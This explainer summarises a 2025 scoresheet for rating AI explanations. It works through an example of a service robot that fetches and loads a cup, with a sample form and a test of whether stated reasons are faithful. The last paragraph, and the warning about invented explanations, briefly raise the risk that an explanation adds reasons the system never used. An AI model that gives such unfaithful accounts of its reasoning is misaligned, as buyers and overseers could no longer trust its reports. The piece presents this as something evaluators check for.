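A buyer can't judge from a few good answers whether a robot's explanations are faithful to its reasoning. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) present a one-page form with a section on this, called *veracity*. It is used to rate the reliability of a system's explanations as low or high and to record what the developers did to ensure it. Winikoff and his colleagues warn that invented explanations can be worse than none.

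One of their six examples is a mobile service robot that can bring someone hot coffee with sugar. Its planner logs what it did and why. They consider its explanations reliable because the information comes directly from the planner, but the developers have to put each answer together by hand.

The cup robot can do better on that last point if its planner records the reason for each choice and a program turns the record into fixed sentences. Its form might look like this:

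| Section | Entry for the cup robot |
|---|---|
| Basic information | The source code and the developers are available. There is no training data. |
| Veracity | High, because answers come from reasons the planner logged when it decided |
| How it works | Explained, with a list of its actions and their preconditions |
| How well it works | Not explained, because nobody has measured how often it drops cups |
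| Features of its answers | People can ask follow-up questions, but answers include no level of confidence |
| Concepts it uses | Beliefs, goals and actions |
| Questions it can answer | "What did you do?", "Why?" and "Why not the cup first?", but not "What if?" |
| Automation | Full |

The buyer can test the veracity rating by looking for two situations in which the robot behaves differently even though its stated reason is true in both. For example, the robot goes to the dishwasher first when the door is closed and to the table first when the door is open. If it says it went to the dishwasher because the cup is dirty, that can't be the whole reason, because the cup is dirty in both cases. "The door is closed" passes this test because it is true only in the case where the robot goes to the dishwasher first.

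A high rating covers only how well the robot's answer matches its reasoning. If the camera mistakes a bowl for the cup, the robot will faithfully report loading the cup. The rating would also need rechecking if the developers replaced the fixed sentences with a language model, which could add reasons that aren't in the log. Only Winikoff and colleagues had used the scoresheet when they published it, so no one had yet shown that a buyer and a manufacturer would give the same robot the same rating.
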